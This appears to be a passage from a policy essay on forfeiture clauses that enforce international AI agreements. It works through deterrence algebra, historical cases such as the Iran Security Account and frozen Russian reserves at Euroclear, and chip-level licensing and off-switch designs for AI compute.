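Rules on notice of withdrawal need the same care, because Canada avoided Kyoto's deduction by withdrawing. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A state that has decided to race ahead may refuse. A forfeiture clause should therefore stay in force until the notice period ends, and any case that began before then should continue after the state has left.

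## How large the stake must be

A trigger that misses some breaches and sometimes fires on innocent parties can still deter breaches if the stake is the right size. The stake must be large enough that a breach isn't worth the risk, but small enough that a state that means to comply will still sign despite the risk of a false alarm. Simple algebra gives both limits. The values below are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

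| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | What the owner gains from a breach | 30 |
| B | What the owner gains from membership, compared with staying out | 10 |
| S | The stake | To be found |
| p | Chance that a breach fires the trigger | 0.6 |
| q | Chance of a false alarm | 0.05 |
| d | Discount for delay: at 0.9, losing 100 later hurts as much as losing 90 now | 0.9 |
| a | Chance that the holder carries out the forfeiture once the trigger has fired | 1 or 0.4 |

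### The smallest stake that deters

If forfeiture were immediate and certain after a breach, the stake would only have to match the gain from the breach. Any delay or uncertainty raises the minimum stake.

| What the condition allows for | Compliance pays if | Smallest stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | S ≥ G | 30 |
| The trigger misses 40% of breaches | p·S ≥ G | 50 |
| It also fires on 5% of innocent owners | (p − q)·S ≥ G | 55 |
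| The loss comes later | d·(p − q)·S ≥ G | 61 |
| The holder carries out only 40% of forfeitures | a·d·(p − q)·S ≥ G | 152 |

False alarms raise the minimum stake because they make compliance less rewarding. An owner that complies still has a 5% chance of losing its stake, so complying lowers its risk by 55 percentage points instead of 60.

The case for automatic forfeiture is that it deters with a stake of 61, whereas a clause that governments enforce 40% of the time needs 152. If the owner has only 100 to lose, the automatic clause will deter it but the other will not, even if the owner pledges everything. To deter this owner, a, the probability that the clause takes effect, must be at least 0.61. Partial enforcement can be treated the same way. If governments that account for half of a country's trade ignore restored sanctions, the country loses roughly half the stake, much as if a were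 0.5.

### The largest stake an owner would accept

An owner that intends to comply will join only if the benefit of membership covers its expected loss from false alarms, so B must be at least a·d·q·S. With a = 1, the owner will accept a stake of up to about 222. Any stake between 61 and 222 therefore satisfies both conditions.

Suppose the gain from a breach is 150 instead of 30. Deterring it would take a stake of about 303, but the owner would still refuse anything above 222. Weaker enforcement does not help, because at a = 0.4 the owner would accept a stake of up to 556 but deterrence would take 758.

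No value of a can solve this, because a and d change both limits in the same proportion. A workable stake exists only if G/B is at most (p − q)/q. Here (p − q)/q is 11, so the clause can handle a gain of at most 110. Automatic enforcement lets a smaller stake deter, but no stake will work if the trigger is too inaccurate for the size of the gain.

The partners have to improve the trigger or make membership more valuable. In the case with a gain of 150, raising B from 10 to 14 would be just enough to make the arrangement workable, if the owner has 303 to pledge. In the original case, the trigger must be at least four times as likely to fire after a breach as without one. If a state could hide its work well enough to bring p below 0.2, no acceptable stake would deter it. This could easily happen, because small data centres are hard to find.

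### When human review helps

Letting people review an alarm before the owner loses anything reintroduces discretion. Whether this does any good depends on which alarms the reviewers cancel.

| | p | q | Workable stakes if G = 30 | Workable stakes if G = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.6 | 0.05 | 61 to 222 | None |
| Reviewers cancel half of all alarms | 0.3 | 0.025 | 121 to 444 | None |
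| Reviewers cancel 80% of false alarms and 20% of true ones | 0.48 | 0.01 | 71 to 1,111 | 355 to 1,111 |

Reviewers who are merely lenient double the smallest stake that deters cheating, without making decisions more accurate. Reviewers who can tell a broken meter from a secret training run make it possible to deter an owner facing the larger temptation, if that owner has 355 to lose. But even they raise the minimum stake for the smaller temptation from 61 to 71, because they let some real offenders go. An owner with few assets may therefore be easier to deter without reviewers.

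A panel of the owner's friends would be worse than no panel, because it would tend to excuse real breaches and would have no special skill at spotting false alarms.

### Punishing partners who have done nothing wrong

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, which cannot go to court to enforce their agreements. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modelled firms that agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not what the others sell. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or just that demand was weak. The firms deter cheating by agreeing that whenever the price falls below a set level, they will all raise output for a fixed time and accept lower profits.

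If the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, and every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms know this but must still carry out the price war, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start to cheat.

The same holds for forfeiture. If a clause deters every breach, all its alarms are false. The better it deters, the more likely each alarm is to be false, and the stronger the case for mercy. This is probably the best argument for not letting the partners decide, though a partner that loses its stake would find it hard to accept. It also means that reviewers can cancel an alarm because the meter was broken, but not because the accused state has always been honest.

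In the worked example, an honest owner with a stake of 61 has expected wrongful losses of about 2.7, over a quarter of what it gains from membership. Less certain enforcement would not reduce these losses, because the partners would need a larger stake to deter the same breach, and the two changes would cancel out.

Waiting for more evidence can reduce the stake needed. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that when partners observe one another imperfectly and interest rates are low, reporting information sooner makes cooperation harder. This is because partners who wait can judge several signals together instead of reacting to each one.

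Suppose the clause requires two alarms in a row and the errors are independent. Then p falls to 0.36, but q falls to 0.0025, and the largest gain the clause can deter rises from 110 to 1,430. Deterring a gain of 30 would take a stake of about 105 if the extra delay lowered d to 0.8. But errors are often not independent, because a badly calibrated meter will probably give the same false reading twice.

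Delay is also dangerous when a breach can succeed within days. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) bases its case for stable AI agreements on near-real-time detection, which leaves a cheat little time to build a lead. Here too, partners can take their time deciding whether the stake is forfeited if the suspicious computers are already off.

### Selling the right to break a rule

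The gain from a breach, treated so far as fixed, varies with elections, recessions and wars, so a stake that deters in most years may fail when the gain is unusually large. A stake large enough for the worst year may be more than its owner would accept.

Trade agreements deal with this through escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a promise if it accepts a known penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that know their current domestic pressures but not their future ones. A government keeps its promise unless the gain from raising tariffs exceeds the penalty, in which case it accepts the penalty, raises tariffs for that period and then returns to the agreement. The other government tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day.

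The stake must be large enough to keep governments from escaping their obligations so often that the agreement achieves little, but small enough that a government under severe pressure will forfeit it rather than abandon the agreement. The largest workable stake is the one at which the government is indifferent between forfeiting it and leaving for good. This limit is lower when governments care less about the future.

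Trade practice roughly fits the first half of this. Antidumping complaints, which allege that foreign firms are selling at unfairly low prices, let a government protect an industry without the compensation that the formal escape clause requires. By 2001 governments had invoked the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970, according to Rosendorff and Milner. There were 92 cases under the main American escape clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won relief. The figures cover different countries and years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

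In this model, a government that escapes its obligations penalises itself, and the institution only verifies that it has paid. The penalty is certain as long as the government wants to remain a member. This further limits the size of any stake that its owner still holds, because the owner will leave if the penalty exceeds the value of future membership, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

An open escape can also cost the owner less than cheating in secret. With a stake of 100 and the original values, a secret breach costs the owner 54 on average. If the agreement offered an open escape for 50, the owner would do better to declare its breach, and its partners would learn of every breach instead of six in ten.

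An escape clause that lets a party break a rule in return for a payment suits breaches that the other parties can tolerate, such as keeping some chips off the register for a month during an emergency, but not a prohibited training run that produces a dangerous model, because no payment removes the danger. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no such clause.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, so making an agreement easier to enforce may make it harder to conclude. This applies to AI as much as to trade. A strict forfeiture clause may have the same effect, while an option to escape at a price lowers what each side risks by signing.

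### Punishments that hurt the punisher

The simple model treats *a* as a given number, but *a* is low mainly because the holder also loses when it punishes and so has a reason to negotiate.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, examined which threats remain believable when players can renegotiate. Many models sustain cooperation by having both players stop cooperating forever after one cheats. Farrell and Maskin doubted that real players would do this, since the victim could propose overlooking the offence and both would be better off. They therefore counted a threat as believable only if carrying it out never leaves both players worse off than some other course their arrangement allows.

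Roughly, their main theorem requires a punishment that leaves the offender with less than its agreed payoff however it responds, and leaves the punisher at least as well off as under normal cooperation. Such punishments often exist. For example, if two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, the offender can cooperate for several rounds while the victim does not, after which both cooperate again. The victim gains during those rounds, so it has no reason to end the punishment early.

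Renegotiation can reduce a stake's deterrent effect. Suppose the owner values its stake at 100, and seizing it would cost the holder 20. Both would gain from a deal in which the owner pays to keep the stake. If they split the gain equally, the owner pays 40. An owner that foresees this expects to lose only 40, which is less than the 61 needed for deterrence. If seizing the stake would instead earn the holder 80, the owner pays 90 under the same split, which is enough.

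By this reasoning, the stake should go to somebody who wants it. Williamson objected that such a holder may invent a reason to seize it, which matters a great deal under the two conditions. If pretexts raised q from 0.05 to 0.15, only a stake of about 74 would satisfy both conditions, and if q rose any further, no stake would.

Farrell and Maskin considered only two players. With more countries, it is harder to find a punishment that the others would rather carry out than call off. In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Barrett (1999) proved, using a model with many countries, that only a "small" number can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. That number depends on the problem, and can range from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

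A punishment can also be too dangerous to use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the most advanced AI development. A country that catches the other cheating can restart its own programme in response. With the paper's baseline payoffs, restarting is the better choice, because a race is worth 1.0 to the country and waiting while the other advances is worth only 0.6.

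Gan then uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model's technical side, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather fall behind than race, so its threat to restart the race is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter violations. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and even then the agreement holds only until month 10.4. A deposit avoids this problem because seizing money does not require anyone to restart a race.

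### Stakes and temptations that change

A stake that is large enough at signing may later become too small. If a share of computing power is worth 100 at first and loses a fifth of its value each year, it is worth 64 after two years and 51 after three, which is below the minimum of 61. Equity in a joint project might rise in value as the technology improves, but the gain from stealing the technology might rise too.

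Outsiders can also reduce a stake. American sanctions had already taken away much of what the 2015 deal promised Iran, so Iran had much less to lose from a snapback in 2025, although the voting rule was as strong as ever.

Gan models a temptation to cheat that grows. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 if it breaks out unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. Successful cheating therefore adds 0.7, while getting caught in time leaves a country 2.2 worse off than succeeding. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, even though 68% of any attempts would still succeed.

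Timely detection gets harder during the pause because computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the country behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors then have less time to find the programme, so monitoring has to be more intensive and expensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, although neither has moved ahead. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if it cost twice as much. All these dates depend on illustrative payoffs and costs, so the direction of the effects matters more than the exact numbers.

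Gan's model has no deposits, but one is easy to add. Suppose a country caught in time also lost a deposit worth 1.0 on the same scale, two-thirds of what it gains from cooperating. The necessary chance of detection would fall from 32% to 22%, and the agreement could last until about month 30 at the original monitoring cost. These estimates are optimistic because Gan leaves out false findings, which would make each country more reluctant to post the deposit. Still, they suggest that a stake can partly substitute for inspections, which may be harder to obtain.

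### An offender with nothing left to lose

Once an owner has lost its whole stake, the clause no longer gives it any reason to end the breach or avoid a worse one. A forfeiture triggered by a false alarm removes the same incentive, so it can lead an innocent state to commit a real breach.

The partners could divide the stake and take one part for each breach. In the worked example, each part would have to be worth at least 61 to deter the next breach by itself. An owner with 200 to lose could post three such parts, while an owner with 100 could post only one. Dividing the stake also limits the loss from a false alarm to one part.

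Alternatively, the offender could earn the stake back. In Farrell and Maskin's construction, the punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds and starts again if the offender cheats during it. The offender's prospects improve with each round it accepts, so it has more and more to lose by cheating. Because the loss is temporary, the amount at risk has to be larger than it would be with a permanent loss to deter the original breach.

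This works only if the offender believes it will get the stake back. Iran had little reason to expect that after September 2025, because a single veto could keep the sanctions in place. An agreement could set the conditions for restoration in advance and return the stake by default once the offender has met them, unless an independent panel finds a new breach.

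## Who holds the stake and who carries out the forfeiture

The less often a forfeiture clause takes effect, the larger the stake has to be. How often it takes effect depends largely on who holds the stake when the trigger fires. If the offender still has the money, somebody must make it pay, whereas a rival that already holds the money only has to keep it.

| Where the stake is | Who must act for the owner to lose it | Who could prevent the loss |
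|---|---|---|
| With the owner | The owner, by paying | The owner, by refusing |
| With a rival | The rival, by refusing to return it, and by changing its laws if it wants to keep it for good | The rival's own courts, allies and banks |
| With a third party | The third party, on instructions from a tribunal or agent | The third party, or anyone who can sue or pressure it |
| Inside an organisation, as a right to vote or use its facilities | Officials, by leaving the owner out | The other members, by letting the owner take part anyway |

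### A neutral bank: the Security Account of 1981

Iran and the United States used a neutral bank to settle the crisis that began in November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and President Carter froze Iran's assets. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran freed its 52 remaining hostages and the United States released the assets. American companies with claims against Iran had to drop their lawsuits at home and go to a new tribunal in The Hague. They also lost their hold on Iranian property that American courts had attached for them, so Iran agreed to leave some money in a Security Account.

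The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes the account's terms and early history. The account opened with 1 billion dollars at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. Algeria's central bank was the escrow agent, the neutral party that gave the subsidiary its instructions. When the Tribunal ruled for an American claimant, the money came out of the account. Iran could not stop the payment, and the United States could not take the money for anything else.

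Iran also promised to refill the account promptly whenever it fell below 500 million dollars, until the Tribunal's president certified that every award had been satisfied. The refills had to come from money that Iran still held. Iran kept this promise for years, but on 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance fell to 253.6 million dollars. The bank notified the parties the same day, and this time Iran did not bring the balance back to the minimum.

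The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in September 1993. Iran answered that the account already held enough, because by the 1999 hearing only two private claims were left, worth at most $62 million before interest. The United States replied that its own counterclaim took the total above $500 million. In December 2000 the Tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since 1992, but it did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. Iran did not, and in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) the Tribunal "requested" that Iran refill the account, its usual wording for an order, and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce the order.

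The United States had proposed two remedies that did not need Iran's cooperation. The first was to pay any money it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, which the Tribunal rejected in 2000 because it would not assume that Iran would stay in breach. The United States also wanted the Tribunal to stop hearing Iran's own claims until the balance recovered. The Tribunal refused in 2004 because its job under the Accords was to decide claims. The drafters could have written either remedy into the Accords in 1981.

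The account worked well for the claimants. At a hearing in September 2003, Iran's representative told the Tribunal that no private American claims were left unpaid. Iran's breach had cost those claimants nothing, and Iran reasonably argued that the guarantee was now larger than its purpose required. The Tribunal observed that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as Iran paid its debts, but had not. A state that posts a deposit in a joint project would be wise to ask for a schedule that reduces the deposit as it meets its obligations.

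### A rival's bank: Russian reserves in Brussels

Russia kept reserves in Europe as savings, not as a stake offered to the European Union, and the EU froze them within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The freeze is still the largest recent test of what governments can do with a rival's money already held on their territory.

Roughly 185 billion euros of it is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). Euroclear carries out the freeze by not paying.

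Until December 2025 the freeze, like the EU's other sanctions on Russia, depended on unanimous renewal every six months. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans transfers of the reserves without setting an end date, so the freeze no longer lapses without a renewal vote. Adopting it required only a qualified majority of at least 15 countries. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, pointed out that the reserves would stay frozen even if the EU ended its other sanctions on Russia.

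Under the regulation, the ban ends when Russia has stopped the war, has paid enough reparations that rebuilding Ukraine does not burden the EU, and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy. But the European Commission must propose an amendment to wind it down, and a qualified majority, including at least 15 governments, must adopt it. Previously, a single government could cause the money to be released by objecting to keeping it frozen. The Commission must review the ban every year, starting by 31 December 2026.

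Taking the money permanently has proved much harder. In late 2025 the Commission wanted to lend Euroclear's cash to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected because Euroclear would still have owed the money to Russia's central bank, and would no longer have had the cash if a court or a peace agreement later required it to pay.

Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November 2026 that Russian funds made up more than 80% of its balance sheet and that no amount of capital would let it survive a confiscation, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). Its shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, wanted the other governments to share the risk without a limit. They refused, and the EU agreed on a 90-billion-euro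 loan for Ukraine without using the Russian reserves.

Since 2024, the EU has given Ukraine most of the profits that Euroclear makes by investing the cash building up there. In the preamble to the 2025 regulation, the governments do not change who owns Russia's assets, but they maintain that this cash does not belong to Russia's central bank.

By August 2026, the idea of using the reserves themselves had returned (Euronews, *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets*, 2026). Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, responded that the reasons for opposing it "have not magically disappeared" (Euronews, *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets*, 2026). In late November, EU leaders talked for 14 hours without agreeing on another 45 billion euros for Ukraine, and they still disagreed about the Russian assets (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine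 hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

Russia has gone to court in several places. In February 2026 its central bank challenged the regulation before the EU's General Court, in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026) reports the bank's complaint that the freeze is indefinite and leaves it without judicial protection. The complaint is partly right, because no ruling that Russia obtains over the transfer ban can take effect in the EU while the regulation is in force. But the central bank may still ask a court to review whether withholding payment was legal.

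The central bank's better argument is about the regulation's legal basis. The EU passed the regulation under a power meant for economic emergencies, which requires only a majority vote. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is really a foreign policy measure. If the General Court agrees and annuls the regulation, the freeze could again depend on unanimous renewal.

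Other cases target the holder. Russia's central bank asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters to seize documents, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026), and a court in Moscow has moved to recover 217 billion euros from the company. The Security Account agreement included protections against this sort of trouble. Anyone suing the Dutch bank had to do so in Amsterdam, and neither it nor the Algerian central bank was bound by a Tribunal decision that harmed its own rights under the agreement. A custodian without such protection has good reason to freeze a disputed stake and pay nobody.

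### Votes that stop counting

A right that exists only inside an organisation does not need a bank to hold it. The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund in Luxembourg, lends to euro-area governments that can no longer borrow on the markets. Its members have promised about 700 billion euros of capital but have paid in only about 80 billion. If the fund is about to default on its own debts, its managing director can call for more of the promised capital, and members must pay within seven days.

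Under Article 4(8) of the ESM treaty, a member that misses a payment on its capital, or on its own rescue loan, cannot vote until it pays, and the voting thresholds are recalculated without it. Germany, for example, has about 27% of the votes and can normally block any decision that needs 80%. If it failed to pay, the others could decide without it. They would also have to cover the missing money for the time being, but Germany would still owe it.

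No member has lost its votes under this rule, and the fund has never made an emergency call for capital. But the rule has influenced at least one member. In 2014 Germany's Constitutional Court told parliament to budget so that Germany could always pay a capital call in full and on time, because otherwise it might lose its say over how the fund used German money.

The ESM rule resembles Article 19 of the UN Charter, which UN members avoided applying to the Soviet Union in 1964 by holding almost no votes. The ESM's members could do the same for a large country, but it would be harder because the fund has to make decisions quickly in a crisis and a member can challenge a decision before the EU's Court of Justice. Neither safeguard would matter to a government that had already decided to leave, because it would no longer need its votes.

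### Losing a share of an oil field

Oil and gas companies go further and take the defaulting partner's property. They usually develop a field together under a joint operating agreement, in which each owns a percentage of the licence and pays the same percentage of the costs. The partners cannot delay drilling while one of them looks for money, and they can all lose the licence if they don't complete the work they promised the government.

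A typical default clause, like those in the industry's model contracts, works in stages:

1. The operator, the partner that runs the field, notifies the company that has missed a payment.
2. Within days, that company loses its vote, its access to technical data and its share of the oil. The other partners pay its costs in the meantime.
3. If it has not paid with interest after a cure period, often thirty or sixty days, the others may demand its whole share of the licence, sometimes for nothing and sometimes at a discount.
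4. The defaulting company must sign the transfer. If it refuses, the others can sign for it, using a power of attorney that it granted when it joined.

The power of attorney prevents the owner from obstructing the transfer, but others can still stop it. The partners may choose not to demand the share if the field is doing badly, because they would also take on its future costs. In most countries the government must also approve any change in who owns the licence.

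If a company owns 20% of a field worth $1 billion and misses a payment of $5 million, it could lose a share worth $200 million, forty times what it owed. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach instead of protecting the other side's interests, and a defaulting partner can argue that a forfeiture clause does this.

English courts have ruled both ways on forced transfers of shares. In *Jobson v Johnson* (1989), a man who was buying shares in Southend United football club by instalments had agreed to sell them back for 40,000 pounds if he defaulted. The Court of Appeal held that this was a penalty, because the price stayed the same however much he had already paid. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the founder of an advertising group had sold most of his shares and promised not to compete with the buyer. When he broke the promise, he lost payments of up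 to about 44 million dollars and had to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The Supreme Court upheld both terms. It asked whether the consequence was "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the buyer, who had paid largely for the founder's loyalty.

The later test suits oil partners because they have a legitimate interest in everyone paying on time. Few courts have ruled on these clauses in oil contracts, partly because the companies tend to settle disputes in private arbitration.

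In the worked example, deterring a breach worth 30 to the owner required a stake of at least 61. If the breach also cost the partners 30, a court that allowed them only compensation would cut the stake to 30, about half of what is needed. Founders of a joint company can reduce this risk by choosing where to register it. Delaware's statute on limited liability companies, for example, expressly lets members agree that a partner who fails to contribute forfeits its interest.

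### What states may do without the owner's consent

Agreements between governments raise different legal problems, most of which come from trying to take a stake that its owner never agreed to lose.

*State immunity* generally prevents a country's courts from judging another state's sovereign acts or seizing property the other state uses for public purposes. Central bank reserves have especially strong protection. A state can waive its immunity, but letting a court hear a case does not also let it seize property, so a forfeiture clause should cover both. In the agreement that set up the Security Account, the parties waived "any immunity" in disputes over it before the Tribunal and certain courts. Having a neutral bank pay on a tribunal's instructions largely avoids the problem, because no court has to seize anything.

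Immunity mainly limits courts, and lawyers disagree about whether it also protects reserves that a government freezes by legislation. Such a freeze usually needs another justification, most commonly that it is a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate and must end once the offender complies. It must also, as far as possible, let the state that took it resume its own obligations afterwards.

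Freezing money fits these rules, and the EU's governments took care to call their transfer ban temporary and reversible. Spending the money is harder to reconcile with the rules, because the EU might be unable to give it back. Supporters of confiscation reply that Russia owes Ukraine far more in damages than the reserves are worth, so nobody would ever have to return them. No international court has accepted that argument for central bank reserves.

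Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to a *material breach*, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The injured party to a two-party treaty may then suspend or end it. When a treaty has more parties, the others may suspend or end it for the offender if they all agree. A party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. The party invoking the breach must normally give three months' notice.

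A joint project could not rely on Article 60 alone. One ally of the offender could block its expulsion, and three months is a long time in AI development. Ending a treaty also stops future duties but does not transfer property a state has already paid for. However, the treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, and a state that agreed in advance to lose its deposit cannot easily call the loss an unlawful countermeasure. A forfeiture clause can therefore allow a lawful confiscation of the kind the EU has been unable to carry out with Russia's reserves.

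### Suspending a right or transferring it for good

Even with the owner's consent, the partners have to decide whether a breach suspends the stake or forfeits it permanently. Suspension is safer if the trigger was a false alarm, and states will accept it more readily, but the penalty can be surprisingly small. Suppose the partners freeze a deposit of 100 that would otherwise earn 5% a year, and they keep the interest. A one-year freeze costs the owner about 5. The freeze would have to last about nineteen years to cost the owner the 61 needed for deterrence.

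An owner cannot later recover the votes or computing time it misses during a suspension. A country that loses access to a joint project's chips for six months may have its access restored, but its competitors will have had those six months to advance. Suspension is therefore a serious penalty for stakes that lose value quickly, though a weak one for money or land.

A permanent transfer can compensate the partners, but it gives the recipient a reason to oppose returning the stake. A suspension leaves the owner a reason to repair the breach, but someone has to keep it in force, as the EU found with its renewals.

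The oil clauses start with suspension and allow transfer only after the cure period. A joint AI project could do the same, suspending votes and computing time as soon as the trigger was met and leaving the transfer of the deposit or shares to an independent panel. The suspension should then last until the panel rules. If it ended on a fixed date, the offender could regain its rights by delaying the hearing.

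### The government on the spot

All of this assumes that the holder will obey the agreement. A share in a joint project is an entry in a register, but the project's buildings and machines are in a particular country, and the host state can ignore the register.

In the 1970s the Shah's government lent 1 billion dollars to help build a uranium enrichment plant in southern France. It also acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, the company that owned the plant, with a right to 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled its nuclear plans and stopped paying, but later asked for the uranium. France refused to deliver it. Each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain, but France could withhold the uranium because the plant was on its territory. After a long dispute, the two countries settled over the loan in 1991, and France repaid about 1.6 billion dollars.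 Iran remained a shareholder but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

Registering a company abroad may not protect the stakes in it either. The company that ran Sakhalin-2, a large gas project in Russia's Far East, was based in Bermuda. In June 2022 President Putin ordered its rights and property transferred to a new Russian company, and foreign shareholders had one month to ask for equivalent stakes. The Japanese firms Mitsui and Mitsubishi asked and kept theirs. Shell did not ask, and its 27.5% stake later went to Gazprom.

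In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies, probably American, develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Foreign governments would then have a peaceful way to gain some profit and influence, which might make them less desperate to race or to sabotage the leader. For this to work, they have to believe that the host country will respect their shares.

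Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than weapons manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying and spreading jobs across many political districts. An AGI company could make enormous profits with few employees, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment. In the full version of the plan, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The table lists the safeguards Bostrom suggests and a weakness of each.

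| Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Public pledges by political leaders | Their successors can break them |
| Laws and treaties that protect investors | A legislature can repeal a law, and a state can refuse to pay damages |
| Overseas holding companies for some of the intellectual property | The host still controls the staff and machines on its territory |
| Data centres in several countries | The host keeps whatever is at home |
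| Keys that let a group of foreign governments halt the data centres | The host has physical control of the machines and may find a way around the lock |
| Shares for politically powerful people at home and abroad | The host can compensate its own elite and nobody else |

The keys would make a halt the default. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any group of six or more could stop the data centres by staying silent.

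Spreading the data centres across countries gives other governments something to seize in return, which Bostrom describes as a last resort. Suppose a project is worth 100, the host owns half the shares, and 70 of the value is in data centres on its territory. The host has 50 if it respects the shares, but 70 if it seizes everything at home and loses everything abroad. It gains from seizure unless at least half of the value is abroad, which is the same as the foreigners' share of the company. This calculation leaves out the damage to the host's reputation, which would favour restraint, and the possibility that the host already has a copy of the trained model, in which case losing the foreign data centres would hurt it much less.

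A host could also leave the shares intact and withhold the technology, as France did with the uranium. Bostrom expects that a host might restrict sales of the most advanced AI to other countries on security grounds. Foreign shareholders would still receive dividends, but a government that joined to avoid falling behind militarily would not get the technology it needed.

A forfeiture clause would increase the danger if the host's courts or officials decided when it applied, because the host could then take a partner's shares and call it enforcement. The clause would also be hard to use against the host, which controls its own stake. The partners would need something of the host's that they could take without its help, such as a deposit in a neutral bank or data centres in their own territory.

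## Forfeiture built into AI chips and model weights

A host state can ignore an entry in a share register more easily than a chip that has stopped working. Engineers have proposed three ways to build forfeiture into the technology. Chips could need a permission that someone has to renew, the members could encrypt a trained model and split the key among themselves, or several governments could share an off-switch. Each method could deprive an owner of computing power or a model without the owner's consent. But apart from simple counts of operations, none can establish that anyone has broken the agreement, so people still have to decide that, and the design determines who they are.

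### Permissions that run out

An ordinary off-switch sends a signal, which an owner can avoid by hiding its chips or disconnecting them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore reverses the default, as Bostrom's keys would for whole data centres, so that a chip stops unless a permission arrives. It would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers up, its usage allowance is zero.
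2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to whoever grants permission.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot use an old licence again.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, essential circuits stop.

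Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each run this check, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because a courier could bring the licence on a storage device.

Petrie and Onni Aarne describe a more ambitious system in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can prove what the chip has done and enforce rules about what it may do. For example, it could block the training of any model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The rules are part of the chip's firmware, its built-in software, and a group of major states or blocs, called approvers, controls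 them:

- New rules take effect only if every approver signs them.
- Each version of the rules has a limited lifetime, for example three months.
- If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one.
- If they do neither, the chips lock down or fall back to a restricted set of uses.

The stake is the use of the owner's own computers. The owner would normally hold this stake and could refuse to give it up, but here the chips stop working by default.

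In three months, an owner that has started to cheat could use a site with 10,000 H100s to perform thirty times as many operations as the MIRI draft treaty allows in one run. Petrie's allowance counts operations instead of days, so the authoriser could limit it to a tenth of a prohibited run, or about seven hours' work for such a site. But the authoriser would then have to sign a new allowance more than three times a day, and any delay would interrupt honest work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection.

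In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, the chip enforces a signed budget and an expiry date by itself. People elsewhere judge whether the system has done harm and whether to sign the next licence.

### Who can refuse to sign

If AI chips run on a licence that lapses unless it is renewed, whoever may withhold a signature can decide whether the chips keep running. If the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other countries, the danger depends on how many of the three must sign for renewal.

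| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one approver | One approver demands concessions in return for its signature |
| Any two | Any two approvers together | Two approvers make demands of the third |
| Any one | Only all three together | One approver secretly keeps the old rules in force on its own chips |

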